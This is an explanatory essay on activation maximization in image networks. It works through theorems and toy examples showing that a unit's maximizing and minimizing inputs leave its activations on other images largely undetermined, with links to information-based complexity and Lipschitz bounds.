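# What the maximizing input of a neural-network unit can and cannot reveal about the unit

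## What is activation maximization, and what is it expected to show?

Neural networks that process images compute in layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer calculates new numbers from the output of the one before, and the last layer returns the result, such as a label. A *unit* is one component of a layer, either a single neuron or a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image. The number a unit returns for a given image is its *activation*. The network's weights don't change after training, so a unit and all the layers below it form a fixed function f that maps an image x to a number f(x).

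*Activation maximization* is the search for the image that makes this number as high as possible. Researchers call the resulting picture a *feature visualization* and present it as showing what the unit detects. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found that one cell fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus, and activation maximization is a search for the preferred stimulus of an artificial unit.

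### The search

In symbols, the target is

x* = arg max f(x),

where "arg max" means the input at which f is highest, not the height itself. Nobody can try every image, so the usual method is gradient ascent. It begins with random noise. For each pixel, the computer works out how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇f(x). One step then shifts all the pixels at once:

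new x = x + ε ∇f(x),

with ε a small step size that the researcher picks by trial. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation, except that training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values a and b, and a unit computes f = 3a − b. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. At the starting image (0.5, 0.5), the activation is 1. A gradient step with ε = 0.1 changes the image to (0.8, 0.4) and raises the activation to 2.

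In this example, every further step raises f, so the search never ends. Finding a maximum therefore requires limiting the allowed inputs. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, held the overall magnitude of the image fixed. Another common choice is to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The toy search then ends at (1, 0) with an activation of 3.

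Units deeper in a network have far more complicated functions, and gradient ascent may stop at a local peak that is not the highest one. It also tends to end in high-frequency noise that means nothing to a human observer. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) calls this tendency a drift toward adversarial maxima. Practitioners add constraints to make the images legible.

### Synthesized images, photographs and minima

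A simpler way to find a strongly activating image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues describe several problems with this method. Every unit must be tested on a large image set, which may not contain the most informative images. The top photographs can also be ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. It is also hard to summarize many top photographs in one description. A synthesized image avoids some of these problems because the search starts from noise, and nothing drives the search to add a branch unless the branch raises the activation.

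One advantage of photographs, though, is that one can sort them by activation and look at the middle of the range as well as the top. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that optimization generally yields one extremely positive example and, with some ingenuity, a very negative one.

That negative example, the input that makes f(x) as low as possible, often appears next to the maximizing input for two reasons. It gives a sense of scale, since an activation of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the unit's lowest value is 2.9 or −50. It also provides contrast, since two images that differ in many ways narrow down what the unit responds to better than one image does. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in *From Activation to Intervention*, using photographs instead of synthesized images. Their units were features from a sparse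 autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Like other units, each feature is a function from images to numbers. A language model saw examples for a feature and then judged which of two new images activated it more. On bird photographs, with features from the vision network DINOv3, it was right 66.3 percent of the time after seeing only strongly activating examples and 73.0 percent after also seeing weakly activating ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

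### What proponents claimed

Erhan and colleagues looked at the maximum because it "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", meaning the simplest informative approximation, to be corrected later. This reasoning is sound for first-layer units, because such a unit takes a weighted sum of pixels, and the maximizing input of fixed magnitude is then proportional to the weights. The researchers hoped that something similar would hold in higher layers.

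"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (Erhan et al., 2009) reports experiments on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, the search ran from nine random starting points, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. The paper concludes that a unit's response seems to have a single dominant peak, and that displaying it gives "a good characterization of what the unit does". Agreement between runs is evidence that the search finds the peak reliably, but it doesn't show that the peak characterizes the unit, because a function with one peak can have almost any shape away from that peak.

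With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single result, and they thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect simple pictures of higher-layer units as images grew. They also noted that the method produces a pattern, and the viewer must decide which examples fit it. This matters because any knowledge of the unit's other responses has to come from the viewer's decision.

By 2017 the pictures had become far more striking, and researchers were making stronger claims about what they showed. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization can reveal what a model "is really looking for", because it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the same work, went further and said the researchers could now visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, detects.

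The article was more careful than the announcement. It warned that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it gave an example of a single image that misled. The maximizing image for one GoogLeNet unit showed a pair of eyes under downward-curving edges, so a viewer might have inferred that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Further runs, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from one another, produced some without eyes and one with upward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and those that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. Google Research's 2018 follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, conceded that the earlier work had not explained how the neurons connect to what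 the network does in practice.

Descriptions of the method have changed little since then. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, call it "a direct means to probe what a neuron or channel has learned". They use the same arg max and update step, repeat the 2017 point about causes and correlates, and extend the method to the inner layers of vision transformers, a newer type of network. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to sparse-autoencoder features and describes the result as the visual pattern the feature has learned to detect.

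Activation maximization has also returned to neuroscience. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran gradient ascent on a model that predicts human brain activity, to find what most strongly activates each brain region in the model. For the region that responds to faces, the search produced face-like images. One of them raised the predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did, so Bladon and Bent call such images super-stimuli rather than typical examples.

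Other researchers still want to learn what a unit responds to, but they no longer look for the input that maximizes its activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe feature visualization as a powerful tool for decoding what neurons respond to. Their method adjusts an image until its activations in the layers below the unit are distributed like those of real images. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to both traditional methods, because optimization can produce images unlike anything natural and the results of searching a dataset depend on what that finite dataset contains.

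### Prediction as the test of understanding

Phrases such as "what the unit detects" leave it unclear when a visualization has failed. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearer test. A person sees the inputs that maximize and minimize a unit's activation f, along with the activations at those two points, and then predicts f(x) for a new image x. In the strictest version, the person must give the exact number. In a looser one, any answer within a set tolerance counts, and in the loosest, the person only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the unit's highest or lowest value. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if the pictures do not help even with that last question, they have not given any meaningful understanding of f.

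The test is fair to the method's proponents because they have used it themselves. "This unit responds to dog fur" is a claim about which images will get high activations, and Olah and colleagues checked it by looking at which images did. Work on sparse autoencoders relies on the same idea. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) have one language model write an explanation of a feature from captioned image patches and their activations. A language model then uses the explanation and captions of patches from other images to predict the activation for each of those patches. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

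Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that "understanding" is an imprecise term, and prediction is one of several ways to make it precise. For Zhou and colleagues, explaining a feature means describing how the distribution of natural images changes when one favours images that activate it. Gu and colleagues argue for intervention, which means turning a feature up or down inside the network, converting the altered representation back into an image, and seeing what changed. Bladon and Bent distrust predictive accuracy as a guide to interpretation, since two brain models can predict recordings equally well but differ in which inputs they predict would drive a region hardest. Their objection concerns the accuracy of models, not of people reading pictures, but a version of it applies here too, because a complete table of images and activations would allow perfect prediction without explaining anything.

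The choice of test matters in practice. When Chiaburu and colleagues compared established interpretability measures for sparse autoencoders, the measures correlated neither with one another nor with the prediction score. So a visualization that does badly at prediction might still be useful for something else, such as suggesting a hypothesis to check. But it could not support the most common claim about it, that the picture shows what the unit detects, because that claim also covers other images.

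### Function classes, decoders and two kinds of error

A *decoder* is a rule that takes a unit's visualization and returns a predicted activation for every possible input. It may be a formula, a computer program, or a person's reasoning, such as "that looks like fur, so furry things will score high". The results in the following sections hold for every decoder, so they apply however skilled the viewer is.

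The viewer may also know something about the unit in advance, for instance that its activation never falls as any pixel gets brighter. The *function class* is the set of functions that are possible given that knowledge. If the viewer knows nothing, the class contains every function from images to activations, and the unit is a *black box*. The viewer can determine the unit's activation on a new image only if all the functions in the class that fit the visualization give the same activation for that image.

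A decoder's *worst-case error* is its largest mistake on any input, for the least favourable function in the class. Its *average error* is its average mistake on inputs from a stated source, such as ordinary photographs. The two can differ greatly. If activations run from 0 to 1, and a decoder is exactly right on 999 photographs out of 1,000 and off by 1 on the last, its average error on those photographs is 0.001, while its worst-case error is 1, the largest possible. A worst-case guarantee covers every input, including ones that an adversary picks. The average error doesn't determine the error on an individual image, and it may change completely when the images come from another source.

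Two units can share the same maximizing and minimizing inputs and still respond very differently to other inputs. The following example is slightly altered from one that Geirhos and colleagues use in a proof. Suppose the image is a single pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at brightness 0.2 and their highest, 1, at brightness 0.8. Between those points, the first unit's activation rises slowly to 0.01 at brightness 0.5 and then steeply to 1. The second unit's activation rises steeply to 0.99 at brightness 0.5 and then slowly to 1. Activation maximization returns a pixel of brightness 0.8 for both units, and minimization returns a pixel of brightness 0.2 for both. A decoder given only these pictures must predict the same activation for both units at brightness 0.5, so its prediction will be wrong by at least 0.49 for at least one of them.

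## How much does the maximum of an unrestricted function say about its other values?

The maximum of an unrestricted function reveals "not much" about its other values, according to Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues' conference poster for *Don't trust your eyes*. In the paper, they call this well known and find it paradoxical that researchers use the arg max to explain units without assuming anything about them. Their theorems quantify the uncertainty as half the distance between the unit's highest and lowest activation.

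### The setting

Take an image that consists of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, all between 0 and 1. The set of all such images is the unit cube, [0,1]^d. A unit is a function f that gives every image x in the cube an activation f(x), also between 0 and 1. Class probabilities already lie in that range, and rescaling brings any bounded unit into it. Geirhos and colleagues start with the class of all such functions, including ones that jump wildly between neighbouring images. The only requirement is that f has a highest and a lowest value. (Not every function does. One that equals x below 1 and drops to 0 at x = 1 gets as close to 1 as you like without reaching it.)

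The visualization consists of four items:

- a, the minimizing input;
- b, the maximizing input;
- m = f(a), the lowest activation;
- M = f(b), the highest activation.

This favors activation maximization, because it assumes that the search has found the true extremes and gives the viewer the minimum and both values as well as the picture of the maximum.

A decoder uses these four items to produce a prediction g(x) for every image x. The theorems concern its worst-case error, which is the largest gap between f(x) and g(x) anywhere in the cube.

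### Guessing halfway

A decoder can always ignore both images and predict the halfway value, (m + M)/2, for every x. Since f(x) lies between m and M, this prediction is never off by more than half the range, (M − m)/2, which is Proposition 1 in the paper. If a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.9, the decoder predicts 0.55 and is off by at most 0.35.

Ordinary measurements don't provide that guarantee. In *Optimal Learning*, Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2022) study how to predict a function away from the points where it has been measured. They note that without further knowledge of the function, the error of any prediction can be arbitrarily large. A maximum limits every other value, because none can exceed M. For a unit whose activations run only from 0.50 to 0.52, the halfway guess is excellent.

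But the guarantee comes entirely from the two numbers, m and M. A viewer who has the two images without these numbers knows only that activations lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest error they can guarantee is 0.5. If they know M but not m, they can predict M/2 everywhere and be wrong by at most M/2. Could a cleverer decoder use the images to guarantee an error smaller than half the range?

### Two units with one visualization

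Suppose two units, f1 and f2, have the same minimizing input, the same maximizing input and the same two extreme values. The decoder receives identical items in both cases, so it returns the same prediction g for both. At any image x,

|f1(x) − f2(x)| ≤ |f1(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − f2(x)|,

because going from f1(x) to f2(x) by way of g(x) can't be shorter than going directly. The right-hand side is the decoder's error on f1 plus its error on f2. If two errors add up to at least some amount, one of them is at least half that amount. Any decoder is therefore wrong about f1 or f2 by at least half the largest gap between them. Call this the two-function lemma.

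To see how large the gap can be, take images with a single pixel of brightness x, and two units:

p(x) = x¹⁰ and q(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰.

Both p and q increase throughout the interval from 0 to 1, so each has its only minimum at x = 0 and its only maximum at x = 1, and their visualizations are identical. But p stays near 0 for most of the interval and rises steeply at the end, while q rises steeply at the start and then stays near 1. At brightness 0.5, p returns about 0.001 and q about 0.999. Because any decoder gives the same estimate for both, its error there is at least 0.499 for one of them.

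Nor is 0.5 an unlucky choice of brightness. The average gap between p and q over the whole interval is

∫ (1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ − x¹⁰) dx = 1 − 1/11 − 1/11 = 9/11,

or about 0.82. The inequality behind the lemma holds at every x, so it also holds for averages, and a decoder's average errors on p and q must add up to at least 9/11. One of them is at least 9/22, which is about 0.41. Three simple decoders show the trade-off:

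| Prediction for every x | Largest error if the unit is p | Largest error if the unit is q | Average error if the unit is p | Average error if the unit is q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (halfway) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x (a straight line from minimum to maximum) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| x¹⁰ (a bet on p) | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.82 |

Most people would probably draw the straight line, and its average error on the worse of these two units is as low as any decoder can achieve. Its largest error is still bigger than that of the halfway guess, which uses neither image. Always guessing p gives no error if the unit is p but does very badly if it is q.

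### From one pair to every unit

Theorem 1 extends this to all units. For every decoder and every f, there is a function f′ with the same visualization as f on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range, (M − m)/2. The halfway guess is never off by more than that, so half the range is the smallest error bound that any decoder can guarantee, even with the images a and b.

To prove this, Geirhos and colleagues use two piecewise linear functions. For a single pixel with a below b, the first function stays at m until the midpoint of a and b, rises to M at b, and remains there. The second stays at m until a, rises to M at the midpoint, and remains there. At the midpoint, the first function equals m and the second equals M, so the gap is the full range and the lemma gives half of it.

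This pair is an imperfect example because the function that starts climbing late takes its lowest value at every point from 0 to the midway point, so a is only one of its many minimizing inputs. The two visualizations match only if some rule happens to pick the same point from each flat stretch. Someone who ran the search repeatedly from random starting points could tell the functions apart, because each would produce a different collection of images.

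The functions p and q have no flat stretches, and the same idea works for images of any size. For an image x, let

s(x) = (distance from x to a) / (distance from x to a + distance from x to b).

The number s is 0 only at a and 1 only at b. The units m + (M − m)s¹⁰ and m + (M − m)(1 − (1 − s)¹⁰) are both continuous, and both have a as their only minimizing input and b as their only maximizing input. On any image equally far from a and b, s is 0.5 and the units' values differ by 99.8 percent of the range from m to M. Increasing the exponent brings this difference arbitrarily close to the full range.

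Theorem 1 holds exactly even for functions with a single highest and a single lowest point, although their activations at other images can only come arbitrarily close to those extremes. If a decoder's prediction differs from the halfway value at any image other than a and b, some function with the right visualization has an activation there so near the opposite extreme that the error exceeds half the range. If the decoder predicts the halfway value at all those images, the activations of a continuous function still approach M as x approaches b, so the error again comes to half the range.

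A second weak point is the extension to other losses. Geirhos and colleagues measure error at the single worst image for simplicity, and add that their results could be extended to any other strictly convex loss, a family that includes squared error. But a large worst-case error is not enough to extend the results to a loss averaged over images. It would be enough for a list of n numbers, because the largest is at most n times the average size, so a large worst case implies an average that is not negligible. No such factor exists for a function on the cube, which has infinitely many values. Binev and colleagues give the example of a function on [0,1] that equals 1 at every data point but has a root-mean-square size as near 0 as one likes, provided its spikes are narrow enough.

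This difficulty affects the pair of functions in the paper's proof. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.51, the two functions agree everywhere outside a narrow strip, and their average gap over the interval is half a percent of the range. This pair shows only that some decoder error averages a quarter of a percent. A critic could fairly answer that such a decoder is good enough.

The units built from s refute that answer. If neither visualized image is more than twice as far from a given image as the other, then s lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and the two units differ on that image by at least 98 percent of the range. If a source of photographs supplies only such images, every decoder has an average error of at least 49 percent of the range on one of the two units. For a viewer who knows nothing else about the unit, the average case is therefore about as bad as the worst case.

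### Nearer to the top or to the bottom?

By Theorem 2, no decoder is guaranteed to pass even the loosest version of the prediction test, which requires only deciding whether f(x) is nearer to M or to m. For every decoder and every non-constant f, there is a function f′ with the same visualization as f and an image x for which the decoder gives the wrong answer about f′(x). The functions p and q prove this for the visualization they share. The decoder has to give the same answer for both, but at brightness 0.5, p is nearer its minimum and q is nearer its maximum, so the answer is wrong for one of them.

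In this form, the theorem guarantees only that the decoder is wrong for at least one image in the cube, which could be true even of a decoder that answered correctly for every photograph ever taken. The example supports a stronger statement. The activation of p is above 0.5 only for brightness above 0.933, and that of q is above 0.5 for any brightness above 0.067. The right answers for p and q therefore differ on 87 percent of the interval, so any decoder is wrong about one of them on at least 43 percent of the interval. With exponent 100 in place of 10, the figure is 49 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

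### What "No" means

Geirhos and colleagues summarize their results in a table of questions, such as whether a visualization lets one predict f(x) approximately. For unrestricted functions, every answer is "No", which is easy to mistake for a stronger or weaker result than it is.

The claim that visualization fails is of little concern if it means only that visualization fails for some unit, and it is false if it means that visualization fails for every unit and every decoder. Given any visualization, a decoder can return one function that fits it, as the bet on p does, and it will be exactly right whenever the unit is that function. Failure also can't mean being wrong at every image, because a unit without jumps takes every value between m and M, so even the halfway guess is exactly right at some image.

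The paper proves an intermediate claim: for every f and every decoder, there is an f′ that the viewer can't tell apart from f by its visualization and that the decoder predicts badly. The choice of f′ depends on the decoder. The decoder may predict f itself very well, but the viewer can't tell from the visualization whether they are looking at f or f′.

In an experiment by Judy Borowski and her co-authors, people saw the maximizing and minimizing images of a unit and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, although the task was easier because the photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's activations. Geirhos and colleagues reconcile this result with their theorem by arguing that an observer who is well above chance on f must be well below chance on some other function f′. They compare this to the "no free lunch" results of learning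 theory, under which no prediction method beats the others on all possible problems.

Theorem 2 doesn't quite prove that, because it guarantees only one wrong image. But the claim is true for unrestricted functions. Suppose f has a single highest and a single lowest point, and let g equal f at those two points and m + M − f(x) everywhere else. Then g has the same visualization as f, but every other image whose value was nearer the maximum is now nearer the minimum, and vice versa. A decoder that gets 90 percent of photographs right for f therefore gets 10 percent right for g, and every decoder averages 50 percent over the two functions (ignoring any photograph exactly halfway).

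If f responds to dog fur, the reversed function responds to nearly everything except dog fur, and b is the only image of fur that it responds to. Few people would expect to find such a unit. A viewer who looks at b and predicts high activations for other pictures of fur has ruled out the reversed function, but the grounds for doing so have to come from some belief about what units are like, because the visualization gives none. Believing that activations never jump is not enough, since the pair built from s has no jumps either. The answer "No" does not settle which beliefs would be enough, or whether training a network makes f more likely than its troublesome counterparts.

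### The radius of information

The two-function lemma applies whenever someone has partial information about a function, even if the function has nothing to do with images or neural networks. Mathematicians worked out the general theory well before anyone visualized a unit.

In any function class, if only one function has a given visualization, a decoder can recover that function exactly. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about physical measurements. If several functions have the same visualization, the decoder must return a single function g for all of them, and its best choice is the g that minimizes the greatest distance to any of them. This g is the Chebyshev centre of the set of matching functions, and the minimized distance is the set's Chebyshev radius, which is the smallest error any decoder can guarantee.

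When error means the largest gap, the best prediction for an image x is halfway between the lowest and highest activations that any fitting function gives it, and the guaranteed error at x is half the distance between them. The radius is the largest such error over all images. For unrestricted functions, the possible activations at every image except a and b range from m to M, so the radius is (M − m)/2. Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 are the two halves of this calculation. An extra assumption about the unit helps to the extent that it narrows the gap between the lowest and highest possible activations.

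In 1984, the computer scientists Traub and Wozniakowski, in *Information and Computation*, built a theory around this quantity under the name *radius of information*. They describe it as the intrinsic uncertainty that remains in a problem given certain information, whatever algorithm one uses. *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) explains that the word "radius" is meant geometrically, because the best algorithm picks the centre of the set of possibilities. Traub and Wozniakowski's introductory example is the integral of a function f sampled at n points t1, …, tn. Adding the function c(t − t1)²…(t − tn)² to f leaves the samples unchanged, because it is 0 at every sampled point, but changes the integral by an amount that grows with c, without limit. The samples therefore put no bound on the integral until one restricts the class of functions,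 for instance to those whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. The possible integrals then form an interval, and the best answer is its midpoint.

Information-based complexity grew from this approach. The neighbouring field of optimal recovery studies the same problem, and *Radius of Information for Two Intersected Centered Hyperellipsoids* (2024) remarks that the two fields' concepts differ only in name. Optimal recovery calls the radius the "intrinsic error". *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) credits the worst-case view to a 1977 paper by Micchelli and Rivlin, and describes the choice of the centre as almost a tautology, which doesn't show how to find the centre in practice. Finding it is trivial for unrestricted units but may be very hard for a richer class.

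A natural way to use visualizations is to imagine a plausible unit that fits them and predict from that unit. Traub and Wozniakowski prove that choosing any function that fits the information gives an error of at most twice the radius. The bet on p nearly reaches this bound, with a largest error of 0.998 when the radius is 0.5. The best answer, the constant 0.5, does not fit the visualization, because it never reaches 0 or 1. As Binev and colleagues point out, the centre of a set need not belong to the set, so the predictions with the smallest worst-case error may not describe a possible unit.

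A guarantee can cover either one visualization or all of them. *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023) distinguishes the local worst case, for the data one has, from the global worst case, over all data one could have had. For unrestricted units, the global radius is 0.5, which comes from visualizations whose values are 0 and 1. Theorem 1 is a stronger, local result because it gives the viewer's uncertainty for each visualization, which is half the range between its m and M.

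The radius also depends on the question, which Traub and Wozniakowski treat as a separate part of the problem, alongside the class and the information. If the question is how high a unit's activation can go, the radius is zero, because M is the answer. If the question is how the unit responds to a certain photograph, the radius for the same visualization is half the range. *Computing a Quantity of Interest from Observational Data* considers the reverse problem, estimating a function's maximum from its values at sampled points, which also requires an assumption about the function's class. Without one, a unit's activations on a million photographs don't limit how high its activation can go on some other image.

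Much of this literature, including the main theorems of Binev and colleagues, does not apply to the maximizing input because it concerns linear information, in which doubling the function doubles every measurement. Doubling a unit's activations leaves its maximizing input b unchanged. The definition of the radius still applies, because Traub and Wozniakowski allow nonlinear information from the start. They add that arbitrary nonlinear information is usually too powerful to be interesting and makes every problem trivial, since a sufficiently contrived rule can encode a whole function in its output. Activation maximization is nonlinear but lacks that power, because it reports only one extreme point and, for unrestricted functions, leaves the rest of the function free to vary.

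These fields also study average-case error, which answers the complaint that worst cases are too pessimistic. Averaging over images, as with p and q, still leaves open which unit one has. Averaging over units as well requires knowing how probable each function in the class is. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) defines average-case error this way, with a probability distribution over the class. If the distribution made f and its reversed counterpart equally likely, no decoder would do better than chance at telling top from bottom. The same picture could be very informative under a distribution that strongly favoured f, but nobody yet knows the distribution for trained networks.

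## Which assumptions about the function still leave its other values open?

Researchers can narrow down what function a unit might be, since it belongs to a trained network and its activation may change only gradually as the image changes. Geirhos and colleagues examined a list of such assumptions, roughly from weak to strong, and found that under nearly all of them, the maximizing input still does not determine the unit's other values.

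To show that an assumption doesn't help, they look for two functions that both satisfy it, share a visualization, and differ widely at some image, and then apply the two-function lemma. Their answers are as follows, where the range is M − m, as before:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer M or m? | Error that the paper proves unavoidable |
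|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Half the range |
| It is a neural network | No | No | Half the range |
| It is a network that minimizes an expected loss | No | No | Half the range |
| It is Lipschitz, with a known constant L | No | Only for small L | Half the range, if L is large enough |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No | Half the range |
| It is monotone | No | No | Half the range |
| It is convex | No | No | A quarter of the range |
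| It is affine, with several pixels | No | No | Half the range, for some units |
| It is affine, with one pixel | Yes | Yes | None |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | None |

The assumptions are only roughly in order of strength. For example, x¹⁰ is monotone and convex on the interval from 0 to 1 but not piecewise affine. The rows for Lipschitz, convex and affine units also overstate how much the viewer can learn.

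### Neural networks

A function belongs to the neural-network class if one can write it as a series of matrix multiplications with a simple function applied to each number in between. The usual choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take an image with one pixel of brightness x, and two small networks:

u(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5)

v(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5)

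Both u and v keep rising from 0 at black to 1 at white, so their visualizations are identical. At brightness 0.5, u returns 0.01 and v returns 0.99. A decoder given only the visualization must produce the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 0.49 for one of them. The two networks have the same architecture, bend at the same place and differ only in two weights, so knowing the full architecture would not help a viewer tell them apart.

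Geirhos and colleagues use a similar pair with three straight pieces, and rely on earlier work to show that networks can represent it. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) shows how to build a network from a list of a function's slopes and bends. A function of one input with p pieces needs only p − 1 hidden neurons if its leftmost or rightmost piece is flat, as in this pair, so two neurons are enough here as well.

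With more inputs, the class remains enormous. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, and every such function is exactly some ReLU network. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved that the networks can be much smaller than earlier bounds had suggested. The number of layers needn't be large either. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) proves that a function of d inputs needs at most

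⌈log₆((d + 1)/2)⌉ + 1

hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, for which the formula gives eight. If nothing limits the number of neurons per layer, then learning that a unit has eight hidden layers below it excludes no continuous piecewise affine function of the photograph.

These functions can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as we like. Assuming that a function is a neural network therefore adds little to assuming that it is continuous, and the pairs of continuous functions in the previous section show that continuity leaves the function's other values open.

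### Networks that minimize an expected loss

Training may narrow down which functions a network can compute. Most networks learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means adjusting the weights to reduce the average loss on a set of labelled examples. Geirhos and colleagues define a class of networks to represent this. A network f belongs to the class if, for some distribution of images and labels, it has the lowest expected loss of all functions. The loss must belong to the Bregman family, which includes squared error and the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

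The weak point is the phrase "some distribution", because one can choose the distribution to suit the function. Take any network f with activations between 0 and 1. Draw images uniformly from the cube, and give each image x the label 1 with probability f(x) and the label 0 otherwise. For an image with f(x) = p, a prediction of y has an expected squared error of

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p).

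The last term doesn't depend on y, so the best prediction is y = p = f(x). The network f therefore minimizes the expected loss on the distribution made for it. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) proved in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* that the best prediction for every Bregman loss is the average label given the image, which here is f(x).

For example, if 1% of images of brightness 0.5 have the label 1, the best prediction for those images is 0.01, which is the value u returns. If 99% have that label, the best prediction is 0.99, which is the value v returns. We can choose label frequencies in this way to match any network with activations between 0 and 1, so the extra assumption doesn't rule out any of these networks.

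The paper's name for this class, "NN trained with ERM", overstates how closely the class resembles trained networks. The definition includes no training algorithm, no finite set of examples and no realistic data. It also describes an output fitted to labels, whereas a unit in the middle of a network has no labels of its own.

Fixing the distribution would go to the other extreme. The best function would then be unique on the images that distribution can produce, and anyone who knew the distribution could work out the function without a visualization. People's actual knowledge of training is somewhere in between. They have a fair idea of what the photographs and labels were like, but the function class doesn't take that into account.

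### Lipschitz units

A limit on steepness is the first assumption on the list that can rule out u and v. A unit is L-Lipschitz if its activations on any two images differ by at most L times the largest difference in any one pixel. With L = 5, changing every pixel by up to 0.01 can change the activation by at most 0.05. The steepest parts of u and v have a slope of 1.98, so a viewer who knew that L was 1.5 could rule out both.

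Let D be the distance between the minimizing input a and the maximizing input b. By Theorem 4, half the range is again the smallest error that any decoder can guarantee if

2(M − m) ≤ L·D.

The factor of 2 comes from the pair of functions in the proof of Theorem 1. Each goes through the whole range from m to M within half the distance D from a to b, so its slope is 2(M − m)/D. If L allows that slope, both functions belong to the class and the argument from that proof applies. Theorem 5 uses the same condition for the question of whether f(x) is closer to M or to m.

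Since no two images in the cube are more than 1 apart, the condition can hold only if L is at least twice the range. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most 8/255, a common limit in research on adversarial images, can move a unit's activation by nearly its whole range. Then L is about 32 times the range, and the condition holds whenever a and b differ by at least about 16/255 in at least one pixel.

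Real units can be this sensitive, or close to it. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) searched for small image changes that moved the activations of single units in ResNet-50, an image classifier, as far as possible. On average, the activation moved by more than ten times its standard deviation across ordinary images. The paper measured each change by its Euclidean length over all pixels, so its figures don't convert directly into the L of Theorem 4.

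Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made units much less sensitive. Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex were about ten times less sensitive than the units of the ordinary ResNet-50, and units in the adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than those neurons. But a tenfold drop would still leave L above the threshold, at about 3 times the range instead of 32.

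A viewer would also need to know L. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method for large networks. Khromov and Singh instead used the steepest slope at any sampled image as a lower bound and the product of the layers' greatest slopes as an upper bound. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. For a vision transformer, they could report only lower bounds.

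Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true value than the upper bound is, at least near the data. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and dense sampling of the whole input square gave 144. They measured a network's full output, not single units, but the difficulty is the same for a unit. A decoder's guarantee has to cover the steepest place in the cube, so it needs an upper bound. A lower bound above the threshold is enough to show that the guarantee fails, and lower bounds are easier to obtain. The lower bound also rose during training, by factors of 63 and 40 in two fully connected networks that they tested.

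What if L really is small? The entry "only for small L" suggests that the viewer can then at least tell top from bottom. Take one pixel, with activation 0 at black and 1 at white. The activation at brightness x can't exceed Lx, or it would have climbed too fast from 0, and it can't be below 1 − L(1 − x), or it couldn't reach 1 in time. These limits give the following results:

| L | Possible activations at brightness 0.5 | Smallest error a decoder can guarantee | Share of brightness values at which top or bottom stays open |
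|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% |
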